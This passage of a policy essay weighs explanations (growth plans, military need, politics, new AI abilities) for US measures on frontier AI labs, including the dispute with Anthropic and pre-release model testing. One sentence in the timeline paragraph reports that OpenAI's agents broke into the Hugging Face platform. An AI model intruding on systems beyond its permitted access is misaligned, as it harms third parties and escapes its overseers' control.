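| Explanation | Punishing Anthropic | Early testing and holding back models | The Accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth plan | Weak: agencies lost a leading model | Weak: leading models reached customers later | Strong: no new rules or limits on speed |
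| Military need | Partial: explains a change of supplier | Partial: explains tests for security threats | Weak |
| Politics | Strong for the breadth of the measures | Weak: several labs faced similar demands | Partial: a public success for the president |
| New abilities and incidents | Weak: no accident came before it | Strong | Strong |

The growth plan does not explain the first two cases well because both measures worked against it. Under the plan, agencies are to give frontier models to every employee who could use them, but in February the president ordered them to remove one of the best models. In June the Commerce Department took two leading American models off the market, even though the country was meant to be competing with China.

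Military need can explain why the Pentagon wanted a contract without restrictions, but not why a supplier of army boots, for example, should stop using Claude to answer customers' emails. Politics is a better explanation for that. Trump called Anthropic "radical left" and "woke", and Hegseth mocked its connection to effective altruism, a movement that has long worried about AI risk. But politics can't explain why officials also wanted to test models from Google and xAI before release.

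The dates suggest that new AI abilities prompted the testing more than accidents did. The May agreements and the June order came after Anthropic had shown officials what Mythos could do, but before OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July. The August framework and the Accord came later, when officials had both Mythos's abilities and the break-in to consider.

The demands for unrestricted use and for early access both came from officials' wish to decide for themselves how to use a powerful model and when it was too dangerous. They objected more to a company setting the limits than to the limits themselves. The appeals court majority took a similar view when it wrote that the president and the defence secretary must balance the risks. This motive explains the Accord less well, since the Accord hands most decisions back to the companies. The wish for growth is a more convincing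 explanation there, as Trump had vowed that morning not to "stifle" the technology.

A lab that believed this explanation would expect officials to reward tests for cyber and weapons risks and to punish restrictions on the government's own use. It might move staff to those tests and make its restrictions easier for officials to waive. Anthropic has followed that logic only in part. It has helped agencies use Mythos and signed the Accord, but it is still in court over the two restrictions it refused to give up in February.
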